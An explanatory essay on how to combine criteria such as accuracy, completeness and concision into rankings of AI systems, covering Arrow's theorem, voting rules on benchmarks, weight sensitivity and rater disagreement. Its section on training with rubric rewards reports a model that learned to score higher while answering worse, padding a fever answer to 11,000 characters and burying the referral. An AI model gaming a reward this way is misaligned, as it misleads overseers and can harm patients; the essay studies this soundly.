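Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, listed five criteria for choosing between scientific theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Accuracy, scope and simplicity resemble the criteria of accuracy, completeness and concision for AI answers. Kuhn thought that two scientists could accept the same list, weigh the criteria differently and reach different conclusions without either being irrational. Okasha noticed that a criterion ranks theories much as a voter ranks candidates, so Arrow's theorem might apply.

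For AI systems, the theorem concerns rules that take a ranking on each criterion and produce one overall ranking. Ties are allowed, but gaps and cycles are not. Arrow's four conditions then become:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule must produce a ranking however the systems rank on the separate criteria.
- **Weak Pareto.** A system that ranks above another on every criterion must rank above it overall.
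- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of two systems may depend only on their order on each criterion, and not on where any third system ranks.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single criterion may settle the overall order of every pair that differs on it.

With three or more systems, no rule meets all four conditions.

Majority voting, which ranks one system above another if it does better on more criteria, is a sensible rule that can fail. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to published results from HELM, a Stanford University evaluation framework that records speed and output length as well as accuracy. The table shows results for three older models on multiple-choice questions about formal logic. The answers are usually a single letter, so their lengths are close to one byte.

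| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These results form a cycle, so preferring the model that wins on two of the three measures doesn't produce a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues searched through combinations of three measures and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects that the questions cover.

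The Borda rule avoids cycles by awarding points for each place, but it breaks the independence condition. With Terse, Balanced and Thorough, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a third place none. Terse gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points and Balanced gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Adding two poor systems that score below Balanced on everything but are more complete than Terse puts Balanced ahead by 9 points to 8, although nothing about Balanced or Terse has changed.

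In practice, adding a model to a ranking can change the order of the models already in it. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history by their average rank for accuracy, time and length. They then added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15, and Claude 3 Opus, which had been third, dropped below both Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

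Okasha shows that Kuhn and Arrow reached nearly opposite conclusions, though both seem to rule out an algorithm for combining several rankings into one. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable rules and no neutral way to choose among them, whereas Arrow's theorem, if it applies, implies that there are no acceptable rules.

One way out is to accept a dictator by giving accuracy strict priority, which meets the other three conditions. Okasha objects that scientific data contain random error, so a theory that fits them slightly better may only have fitted the error. Ratings of AI answers also contain random error.

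Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two systems, because majority voting then meets all four conditions. A hospital may still find it hard to choose between two bids, but for other reasons.

### Richer information and fewer possible rankings

Arrow's rules use only the order of the systems, so they leave out the fact that Thorough leads Terse by 0.55 on completeness and trails by only 0.15 on accuracy. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that rules that use the sizes of such differences can meet Arrow's other conditions, but only if a difference for one voter can be compared with a difference for another. For AI answers, somebody therefore has to compare a gain in completeness with a loss of accuracy, as the hospital did when it set its swing weights.

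Okasha also describes a weaker kind of comparison that is enough. If every criterion has a natural zero and no negative scores, percentage changes are comparable across criteria even though the units are not. The geometric mean uses this kind of comparison. It ranks systems by the product of their scores, so changing the unit of concision to make every system's score ten times larger multiplies every product by ten and leaves the order unchanged.

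Statisticians already use rules that take more than rankings as input. The Akaike criterion, one of Okasha's examples, scores a statistical model by its fit to the data (the logarithm of the likelihood) minus the number of adjustable parameters. HealthBench Professional's length penalty has the same form. With this richer information, however, many rules meet the conditions, so evaluators face Kuhn's problem of having many acceptable rules instead of Arrow's problem of having none.

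In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Stegenga (2015) doubts that scientists often have such information. Counting parameters measures the simplicity of a statistical model, but biologists in the 1940s who asked whether genes were made of protein or DNA had no parameters to count. Measures of accuracy are partly conventional, since a statistician could add up the fourth powers of the errors instead of their squares. Stegenga adds that philosophers disagree about which criteria to include and how finely to divide them, whereas an election has a definite list of voters.

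In reply, Okasha points out in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015) that the criteria need not share a scale, because percentage comparisons can be enough. He sees little disagreement otherwise, since he had only said that richer information helps in some cases. For AI answers, percentage comparisons suit accuracy and completeness fairly well, because precision and recall have a natural zero. Concision is harder, because word counts are only a stand-in for it and ratings from 1 to 5 have no natural zero.

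Another reply is to reject the condition of unrestricted domain. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that criteria can't produce every possible ranking. His example is a simple model of science with seven theories and two criteria. If ties are allowed, seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways, so two criteria could give more than 2.2 billion pairs of rankings, but at most 511 can occur in the model. One reason is that new evidence can change how well a theory fits but not how simple it is.

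The argument only partly applies to AI answers. Word counts are fixed once the systems have answered, but an evaluator who chooses a rule in advance doesn't know them, and the system that gives the longest answer to one question may give the shortest to the next. The rule therefore has to work for more variety than Morreau's model contains.

Restricting the possible rankings may not remove the problem. Morreau proves a related impossibility for rules that treat all pairs of theories alike, as long as the criteria can order some three theories in every possible way. Okasha accepts that the original condition was too strong for science but notes that Arrow's result also holds for many smaller sets of rankings. He reports an example by the economist John Weymark with two criteria, one of which can order the theories in only one way. If neither criterion has ties, an acceptable rule exists, but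 among any three theories, one criterion alone decides the order of at least one pair.

### Grades in words

Evaluators can also get more information by asking for grades, such as "good" or "fair", on a scale that all the criteria share. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* (2015) proposes giving each grade a number and using those numbers to score theories. This produces a complete ranking that meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for scores instead of ranks.

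In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) objects that such numbers are arbitrary if the grades have only an order. He starts from eight conditions, including versions of Arrow's, and finds that infinitely many rules for combining grades satisfy them. He then adds a condition to protect against mistaken or exaggerated grades. If theory A ranks above theory B overall, raising B's grade on a criterion that already favours B should not improve B's standing.

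No rule can guarantee this for every pair of theories. Only Majority Judgment guarantees it for polarized pairs, in which one theory gets its higher grades on the criteria where the other gets its lower grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed the rule for ranking wines and political candidates. It gives each option its median grade and breaks ties by comparing the grades on either side of the median.

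In Boyer-Kassem's example, an astronomer around 1600 grades Ptolemy's theory good, good and fair for accuracy, consistency and simplicity, and Copernicus's theory good, bad and very good. Both theories have a median grade of "good", and Ptolemy's wins the tie because its other grades are closer together. Copernicus's theory wins if simplicity counts double.

The rule has a serious weakness when there are only three criteria, because the median does not depend on how bad the worst grade is. The medians of the invented scores are 0.90 for Terse, 0.75 for Thorough and 0.65 for Balanced, and Terse would still be first if its completeness fell to zero. This resistance to extreme grades is useful if a low grade is likely to be a mistake, but dangerous if the grade is correct and the answer leaves out what the patient needed.

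A shared scale also assumes that "good" for concision represents the same level of merit as "good" for accuracy, which is much of what was in dispute. People may be able to grade that way, but using the same five words for each criterion doesn't prove that they do.

The order in which grades are combined can also change the verdict. Boyer-Kassem gives a case in which three scientists grade two theories on three criteria. One theory wins if each scientist's grades are combined first, and the other wins if the grades on each criterion are combined first.

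### What happens with benchmark data

Several groups have tried voting rules on AI benchmarks. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers software with eight such rules. In most of its tests the "voters" are tasks rather than qualities such as accuracy, but the problem of combining their rankings is the same.

One study recalculated the leaderboard of GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding datasets, for 30 entries. One entry was human performance, which ranked 15th by average score. It rose to second under both the plurality rule, which counts first places, and the Dowdall rule, which gives one point for a first place, half a point for a second and a third of a point for a third. People had the best results on several tasks, and an average gives no special credit for that. On SuperGLUE, the harder successor, three of the study's voting rules ranked people first. The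 systems are long out of date, but at the time researchers were using the average scores to argue that models had overtaken people.

Gordienko and colleagues looked for conditions under which majority voting is safe. The best known is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. It holds if the systems can be lined up so that, on every criterion, one system ranks best and the ranking falls steadily on either side of it. With an odd number of criteria and no ties, majority voting then produces a ranking without cycles and meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

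The invented systems pass this test when arranged in the order Terse, Balanced, Thorough. Accuracy and concision are highest for Terse, and completeness is highest for Thorough. Majority voting therefore ranks the systems in that same order, with Terse first.

The researchers also tested two other conditions. In one, every group of systems splits into two parts, and each criterion places one part entirely above the other. In the other, no two criteria disagree about more than one pair of systems. The table shows how often at least one of the three conditions held, and how often majority voting gave a clear result, whether or not any of them held.

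| Benchmark and criteria | Comparisons | At least one condition holds | Full ranking exists | One system beats every other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM: accuracy, time, length | 4,731 | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB: accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 63 | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML: accuracy, training time, test time | 80 | 5% | 50% | 76% |

PMLB and OpenML are collections of datasets for testing simpler machine-learning methods. The conditions are sufficient for a ranking to exist but not necessary, so rankings exist more often than the conditions hold.

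Even if a ranking is impossible in general, one can therefore still exist in most particular cases. Cycles are especially rare in small comparisons. When three criteria each rank three systems without ties, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle. In HELM, a full ranking existed every time when all three measures were versions of accuracy, and in 81% of cases when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. Rankings are thus easiest to get when the criteria hardly conflict, which is also when the choice of rule matters least.

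A ranking without cycles can still be poor. On questions about ageing, majority voting put an older version of GPT-4 above a newer one that was more accurate (85.7% against 83.4%). The older version was 0.07 seconds faster, and its answers were shorter by less than 0.03 bytes on average. Each of those advantages counted as much as the difference in accuracy. The result of majority voting also depends on how the criteria are divided. If an evaluator split completeness into essential and helpful content, and Thorough led on both, Terse's two-to-one win over Thorough would become a tie.

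### Profiles and partial rankings

Instead of a single ranking, critics would publish a profile in the simplest case, giving each system's score on each criterion and no total. An evaluator can add a partial ranking without weighting the criteria. It ranks one system above another if the first dominates the second, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. All other pairs stay unranked.

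In the invented example, no system dominates another. Terse beats both rivals on accuracy and concision but trails both on completeness, and Balanced compares with Thorough in the same way. A partial ranking based on dominance therefore places no system above another, which is accurate but not much help to a buyer. Adding criteria makes dominance less likely. If the criteria order two systems independently and without ties, one dominates the other a quarter of the time with three criteria and a sixteenth of the time with five.

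Partial rankings are more informative when an evaluator makes one for each task. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) compared three algorithms for training neural networks by final performance and speed on eight tasks. They left a pair of algorithms unranked on a task if one performed better and the other was faster. They then calculated how typical each of the eight partial rankings was.

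The least typical result came from a network that learned to predict the text of *War and Peace*, where the plainest algorithm beat two that researchers had designed as improvements on it. An average over the tasks would have hidden this. An evaluator of AI answers could likewise compare Terse and Thorough on each of 20 questions, then report how often each dominated the other and how often neither did.

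The publisher of a leaderboard doesn't need a single ranking, because it serves readers with different priorities and doesn't have to choose for all of them. The usual objection is that someone must still choose. A hospital, for example, has to pick one system to install, but it is entitled to use its own priorities. Boyer-Kassem makes a similar distinction about scientific theories. A scientist who has to work on one theory needs a ranking, but a teacher, like the publisher, can cover two, and a funding body can support both.

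Those priorities needn't be exact weights. Suppose a hospital uses weighted addition on the original 0-to-1 scores and says that completeness should have at least as much weight as accuracy and at least twice as much as concision. Under any weights that meet these conditions, Thorough ranks first, Balanced second and Terse third. Another hospital says that completeness should have no more weight than accuracy and no more than concision. Terse then ranks first whatever the exact weights. The order of the other two depends on the exact weights, but the hospital doesn't need to settle it because it is buying only one system.

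If majority voting produces a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest a shortlist, the smallest group of systems in which each member beats every system outside it. On OpenML, 19 datasets had no system that beat all the others, and for 18 of those the shortlist was smaller than the full set of systems. The user can then choose from the shortlist by whichever criterion matters most.

Stated priorities don't always determine a ranking, though. Rofin and colleagues compared seven language models on performance, efficiency and fairness. DeBERTa had the best average performance. But small, fast models did well under the Borda rule when every measurement counted equally, largely because each task had four efficiency measures.

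The researchers then gave performance a weight of 0.4 and the other two criteria 0.3 each. DistilBERT came first when they applied the weights to all the separate measurements at once, but ALBERT came first when they ranked the models on each criterion and then combined the three rankings. Even a user with exactly those priorities would have to choose between the two procedures.

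## How much the choice of rule changes the result

Psychologists who study prediction have found that the weights in a sum often hardly matter. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared three ways of predicting an outcome from several measurements. People studied the measurements and made their own predictions, a regression used the weights that best fitted past cases, and a formula put all the measurements on a common scale and weighted them equally. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with the actual outcome.

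| Outcome | People's own predictions | Equal weights | Regression weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 graduate students | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers, 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat people every time, and they beat the regression in the two smaller samples. A regression on a small sample partly fits chance patterns, and Dawes estimates that it needs 15 to 20 cases per measurement to do better than equal weights. The regression clearly beat equal weights in the sample with 861 patients and 11 test scores, which is well above that ratio.

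*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) explains why imprecise weights do so little harm. With one measurement on a standard scale, the loss in the share of variation explained is the square of the error in the weight. If the right weight is 0.9 and the forecaster uses 0.8, the loss is 0.1², or 1% of the variation. Wainer's general result requires that a higher score on each measurement predict a better outcome and that the measurements correlate positively with each other.

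Dawes also describes a study in which separate ratings worked better than one overall judgment. Doctors rated features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the separate ratings did. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. Evaluators of AI answers rarely have an outcome like survival to predict, so they can usually compare a formula only with another human judgment.

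Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and the LLM judge's decision on each criterion fixed, and changed only how the decisions were combined. They used 1,500 cases, half from HealthBench and half from RubricBench, a benchmark that records which of two answers people preferred. A sum weighted by importance picked the preferred answer 73.2% of the time with one judge and 73.0% with another. Using a different weighting scheme, adding up the points within groups of related criteria first, or doing both gave results between 1.67 percentage points worse and 0.27 better.

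Changing the criteria made a much larger difference. In a separate test with one of the same judges, accuracy was 41.5% when a model wrote the criteria from the question alone and 69.7% when the researchers' method produced them.

This is good evidence that refining the weights in a sum is a poor use of effort while the criteria are still weak. It doesn't show that all rules are interchangeable, because the baseline already weighted each criterion from 1 to 5 for importance, and every alternative was another weighted sum, with no floors or vetoes. Two rules that are each right on 73% of the pairs could also disagree on as many as 54% of them, if they never get the same pair wrong.

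### When the weights decide

Dawes has a neat example of how little weights can matter. Suppose X and Y are uncorrelated measurements on the same scale. One person scores options by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, so each gives double weight to what the other cares about less. Their scores still have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of r, the figure becomes

correlation between the two people's scores = (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

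When r is +0.5, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.93, so the dispute about weights makes little difference. The correlation falls to 0.50 when r is −0.5, and to zero when r is −0.8, at which point one person's scores don't help predict the other's.

Across Terse, Balanced and Thorough, completeness and concision have a correlation of −0.99, so Wainer's second condition fails badly. An evaluator has to measure this correlation among the systems still in contention. Adding a few systems that are bad at everything will make the criteria correlate positively and the ranking look robust, but the choice between the leaders will depend on the weights as much as before.

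In the example, equal weights put Terse first. If the evaluator keeps the weight on accuracy at one third and moves weight from concision to completeness, Terse and Thorough tie when the weight on completeness reaches 0.35, only 0.017 above its starting value.

| Weight on completeness | Weight on concision | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | Above 0.367 | Terse, Balanced, Thorough |
| 0.30 to 0.35 | 0.317 to 0.367 | Terse, Thorough, Balanced |
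| 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.267 to 0.317 | Thorough, Terse, Balanced |
| Above 0.40 | Below 0.267 | Thorough, Balanced, Terse |

An evaluator who cares most about accuracy might choose weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.1 for concision and 0.4 for completeness. Thorough then scores 0.80, Balanced 0.725 and Terse 0.70, which reverses the order of Terse and Thorough. Thorough comes first even though it is the least accurate of the three, because concision, which Terse's score had depended on, lost more weight than completeness gained.

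### Reporting a sensitivity analysis

A table like this one is a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the verdict depends on choices that could reasonably have been different. The most useful number in it is the smallest change that produces a different winner. A buyer learns far more from "Terse ranks first, but Thorough overtakes it if 0.017 of the weight moves from concision to completeness" than from the ranking alone.

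The evaluator can also work out what share of the possible weightings favours each system. If every combination of three weights counts equally, Terse wins in 57% of them and Thorough in 43%. These percentages include weightings that nobody would defend, such as putting everything on concision, so they are not the chances that each system is better. If accuracy must have at least as much weight as each of the other criteria, Terse wins in 74% of the remaining combinations. The evaluator should therefore state which weightings they allowed and why.

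A floor of 0.5 puts Balanced in first place, but no choice of weights does, so a thorough analysis includes at least one non-compensatory rule. The settings within a rule can matter as much as the choice of rule; in Voorhees's pilot, for example, a lower β changed the winner.

In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) scored seven models on 975 questions for correctness, consistency, robustness to rewording, logical coherence, efficiency and stability of reasoning, then added up the scores under seven sets of weights. Six sets, including equal weights and ones meant for medical triage and legal work, ranked the models in the same order. The seventh, meant for small devices, put half the weight on efficiency. Under that set, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed DeepSeek-V3 for second place (0.662 to 0.657), and Phi-2 passed Qwen2.5-1.5B for sixth (0.460 to 0.459). Claude Haiku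 4.5 ranked first under all seven sets.

The weights didn't change which of the seven came out best. The two swaps involved differences too small to mean much, and the researchers didn't test whether such differences could be due to chance. This stability is unsurprising, though, because several of the six criteria measure nearly the same thing.

### Counting the same merit twice

Şenol and colleagues measure correctness by comparing a model's final answer with the right one, and consistency by asking the question three times and comparing the final answers with each other. The two scores correlate at 0.928 across 28 combinations of model and benchmark. Robustness counts only questions that the model originally got right, and only correct answers get credit for efficiency. When all six criteria have equal weights, these four scores, which depend heavily on getting the answer right, make up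 two-thirds of the total.

One set of weights, which prioritizes accuracy, gives correctness 0.50 and consistency only 0.10, because weighting them similarly would largely count one signal twice.

An earlier version of the analysis made the weights look much more important. The software counted two correct answers as inconsistent if their wording differed, and it sometimes found the right answer by accident, as when it matched the "d" in "drastic" to option D. Most of the changes in ranking disappeared once the researchers corrected these faults. So when a ranking changes with the weights, the cause can be bad measurement as well as a real trade-off.

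Double counting can also change the ranking when scores are close. Suppose an evaluator of the three invented systems splits completeness into "covers the main points" and "gives enough detail", and assigns each system its old completeness score on both. With four equal weights, Thorough scores 0.775, Balanced 0.688 and Terse 0.650. Terse falls from first to last, although the evaluator never decided to give completeness more weight.

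Calling the weights equal was also misleading when the Denver police chose a new bullet in the 1970s, a case Dawes presents as a success for equal weights. Officials could not agree on the relative importance of stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders, so two researchers suggested weighting them equally. Ballistics experts' ratings for the last two were almost perfectly related, because both depend on how deeply the bullet penetrates. Penetration therefore got about two-thirds of the weight. The city accepted the result, and perhaps it would have chosen those weights anyway.

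Accuracy and completeness may rise together across a set of systems and still be valuable for different reasons, so a high correlation between two criteria doesn't prove double counting. A better test is whether a gain on one would still be valuable if the other stayed the same. Greater accuracy would be valuable even in an answer that covered no more. Greater consistency is worth much less if the model gets no more answers right, since it may only be repeating its mistakes.

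### Training a model on the verdict

So far the rule has only had to rank a fixed set of answers. Developers also use verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, as Yu and colleagues did, which is a harder test of the rule. Among ordinary answers, one that gets the main point right usually gets many lesser points right too, so most ways of adding up the points rank the answers similarly. But a model trained on these rewards may learn to get the lesser points right without getting the main one right.

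In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions. A judge checked each rubric criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted sum of the results. The researchers then tested the model on HealthBench in two ways. "Coverage" was its score on criteria written for each conversation, the same kind used in training. "Appropriateness" was its score on a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

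After training, the model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It also wrote four times as much. In response to "My baby has a fever", it produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in a long text. Two LLM judges that compared medical answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

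To find the cause, the researchers changed one thing at a time.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum over separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| The same sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group is met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
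| Same criteria, with one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Criteria rewritten as groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing the weights made no real difference, which fits what Qian and colleagues found. Replacing the sum with another rule did, even though the wording of every criterion stayed the same. Capping length hardly improved the answers, so length alone was not the problem. This also makes it less likely that a length penalty would have fixed the summed reward in Heo and colleagues' experiment, although a penalty is not the same as a cap.

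The new rules recovered only a third or slightly more of the lost appropriateness, and gaps in the criteria probably explain some of the rest. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the summed reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test added 0.3, because no criterion forbade it, and deleting the most important advice subtracted only 0.9. No rule can penalise a fault that none of the criteria mention. Mahmoud and colleagues reported the same kind of reversal earlier in 2026 and attributed it to incomplete rubrics, an explanation that these results partly support.

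Addition does not always do this much harm. In the researchers' other tests, training on a sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, changing the rule while keeping the criteria's wording recovered at most 3.2 points. Rewriting the criteria into groups recovered 7.5, so the wording mattered more there than in medicine. One LLM judge scored both coverage and appropriateness, and nobody checked the trained models' answers with patients or clinicians.

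#### Credit that depends on another criterion

Some criteria deserve credit only if the answer also meets another criterion, as with the details about doses in the example of the two medicines. A sum rewards those details even when the answer fails the other criterion, and Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this false credit in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. It is a practical case in which preferential independence fails.

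Their method, GEAR, records in advance which criteria depend on which. It then reduces the score of a dependent criterion when its prerequisite looks doubtful:

adjusted score = own score × [p + (1 − p) × k]

Here p is the prerequisite's score, from 0 to 1, and k is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. The researchers set k at 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a criterion that applies only in certain circumstances. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for the details about doses but only 0.1 for the verdict on safety. With a strong dependency, the details count for 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25, instead of the full 0.9 they would add to a plain sum.

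The researchers trained two models with this reward and with three other rewards. The table gives average scores on benchmarks of medical, writing and legal questions.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gate, with no credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Plain sum, with the conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

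The third row separates the effect of the criteria from the effect of the rule. With the sum unchanged, rewriting "gives correct doses" as "gives correct doses, provided that the advice on safety is right" produced slightly more than half of GEAR's improvement, and the rule produced the rest. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answer to the plain sum's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties, so the gain was also visible outside the benchmarks.

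Lv and colleagues' strict gate did worse than plain addition, whereas giving credit only for whole groups had helped in the medical experiment with Qwen3-4B. One likely reason is that the gate relies on a separate decision by the judge about each prerequisite, and one mistake removes the credit for everything that depends on it. Unlike GEAR, the gate gives dependent criteria no partial credit when the judge is unsure.

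The benefit also depends on getting the dependencies between criteria right. When the researchers assigned dependencies at random, Qwen2.5-7B's medical score was 55.8, slightly below the 56.7 it got with the plain sum. Two people checked 180 of the non-random dependencies and accepted 92% of them, but nobody counted any that were missing.

#### Equal weights with unequal effects

Even when criteria are independent and have equal weights, they may not have equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines judges that give each answer a numerical score on a criterion. The score is positive if the judge rates the criterion as met and negative if not, and it is further from zero when the judge is more confident. Judges are more confident about some criteria than others. The researchers define a criterion's reward gain as the average score of answers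 that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. With one small judge, Mistral-7B, the gain averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

Suppose the judge gives +10 for meeting one criterion and −10 for missing it, but +3 or −3 on each of two others. An answer that meets only the first gets 10 − 3 − 3, or +4. An answer that meets only the other two gets −10 + 3 + 3, or −4, and loses despite meeting more criteria. Swing weighting is meant to correct this problem.

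To correct for this, Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, but the rankings got worse, even though they used the true labels, which an evaluator wouldn't normally have. The share of groups of answers in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. To equalise gains of 20 and 6, an evaluator has to divide each criterion's scores by its gain, which magnifies the random error in the criterion with the smaller gain more than three times as much as in the other.

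Limiting extreme scores worked better than taking a plain average. For each question, the researchers' method divides the scores into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score beyond those medians back to the nearer one. In the invented case, +10 and −10 become +3 and −3, and the answer that meets two criteria wins by 3 to −3. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the method raised the share of exactly correct orders from 75.3% to 77.2% and from 14.9% to 16.1%. Keeping the plain average but using a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, raised the same shares to 84.9% and 37.0%, so for ranking fixed answers, improving the judge helped much more than improving the rule.

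Fan and colleagues also report that a benchmark's official importance weights were no more reliable than equal weights. In four of ten comparisons, the official weights produced a smaller share of exactly correct orders. This is weak evidence against importance weights, because Fan and colleagues define the correct order by the number of criteria each answer meets, which already treats all criteria as equally important.

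The choice of rule mattered more in training than in ranking fixed answers, where limiting the scores had raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by less than one percentage point. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with the stronger judge, using the same criteria and equal weights each time, and ran each version three times. A separate model scored the results on WritingBench. The untrained model scored 43.3, training on the plain average raised that to 45.8, and training on the limited scores raised it to 52.2. The plain average had treated the judge's confidence as a measure of how good an answer was, and correcting that more than tripled the gain from training.

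## Whether disagreement between raters is error or a difference in priorities

Most of these rules start from scores already averaged over several raters. Averaging makes sense if the raters are all trying to measure the same thing and sometimes miss. But suppose two raters prefer Terse's answer and a third prefers Thorough's. The third may have overlooked a mistake, or may need more detail than the other two. Collecting more ratings would cancel out raters' errors, but raters would still differ in how much detail they need.

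### Four causes of disagreement

The simplest cause of disagreement is a slip, a rating the same person wouldn't repeat, such as full marks for accuracy from a rater who missed a false sentence. Another cause is severity, a steady habit of marking low or high, so that one rater gives a 3 where another gives a 4.

Raters may also read a criterion differently. In HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues count completeness as part of correctness, so an annotator who uses the everyday meaning of "correct" will give full marks to a true answer that leaves out half of what the instruction requires. Definitions also change between datasets. Irrelevant information counts against correctness in HelpSteer2 but against coherence in its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

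Two raters can agree on how accurate, concise and complete two answers are and still prefer different ones, because they weight those qualities differently.

| Cause | If the same people rate again | Effect on the order of systems | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | The difference usually disappears | Random | More ratings, or help with checking facts |
| Severity | The difference returns | None, if everyone rates every system | Subtract each rater's average |
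| Different readings | The difference returns | Can favour one system | A clearer definition, with examples |
| Different weights | The difference returns | Can favour one system | None, except choosing whose weights to use |

Different weights should affect overall judgments, and criteria that merge several qualities, but not ratings of accuracy alone.

### Why agreement statistics don't identify the cause

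Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, depends on how often raters use each category. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on tasks for teachers of English as a second language. Practitioners marked answers as passing or failing each criterion and gave the same verdict 89.8% of the time. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for many raters and missing ratings, was only 0.362. Alpha can be low despite high agreement when nearly every verdict is the same. If 91% of verdicts were passes, raters would agree about 84% of the time by chance, and 89.8% is only about a third of the way from 84% to perfect agreement.

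The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It uses a simple model, which *How Far Are We?* (2026) writes out for reports on mathematical problems:

rating = overall average + quality of the answer + severity of the rater + remainder

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) divides the remaining variation in ratings into raters' reactions to specific answers and random error. Differences in how raters interpret an answer or weigh the criteria count as reactions, but they can't be separated from random slips if each person rates each answer only once. If quality accounts for 60% of the variation, the ICC is 0.60 whether the other 40% comes from harsh raters, careless raters or raters with different priorities.

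The amount of disagreement measured also depends on the statistic. Suppose one rater scores three answers 4, 3 and 2, and a harsher one scores them 3, 2 and 1. They never give the same score, so kappa is −0.29, which is worse than chance. But they rank the answers in the same order. The ICC is 0.67 if it counts the difference in severity as disagreement and 1 if it doesn't.

These statistics also fall when the answers hardly differ. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored chatbots' behaviour day by day. Four of the chatbots never left the lowest stage on one scale. The raters agreed most on these four, but alpha for them was nominally negative.

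Raters can agree closely. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between nine people who rated AI answers. Its ICC is higher, at 0.996, because the ICC describes the average of all nine raters' scores. Correlations this high require scores to differ far more between answers than between raters.

### Which criteria people agree on

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared each HelpSteer2 annotator with the others who rated the same answers. A single annotator's reliability was 0.63 for correctness, 0.62 for helpfulness, 0.44 for verbosity, 0.31 for complexity and 0.26 for coherence, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

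Coherence ratings may have low reliability because nearly all the answers were coherent, rather than because coherence is a matter of taste. Wang and colleagues report an average coherence of 3.64 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.65, about half that of correctness (1.27). Correctness has a reliability of 0.63, meaning that real differences between answers account for 63% of the variance in its ratings and disagreement accounts for 37%. As a rough calculation, halving the spread of the real differences would quarter their variance, from 63 to about 16. Reliability would then be 16/(16 + 37), or about 0.30, even if annotators disagreed by no more points about coherence than they do about correctness.

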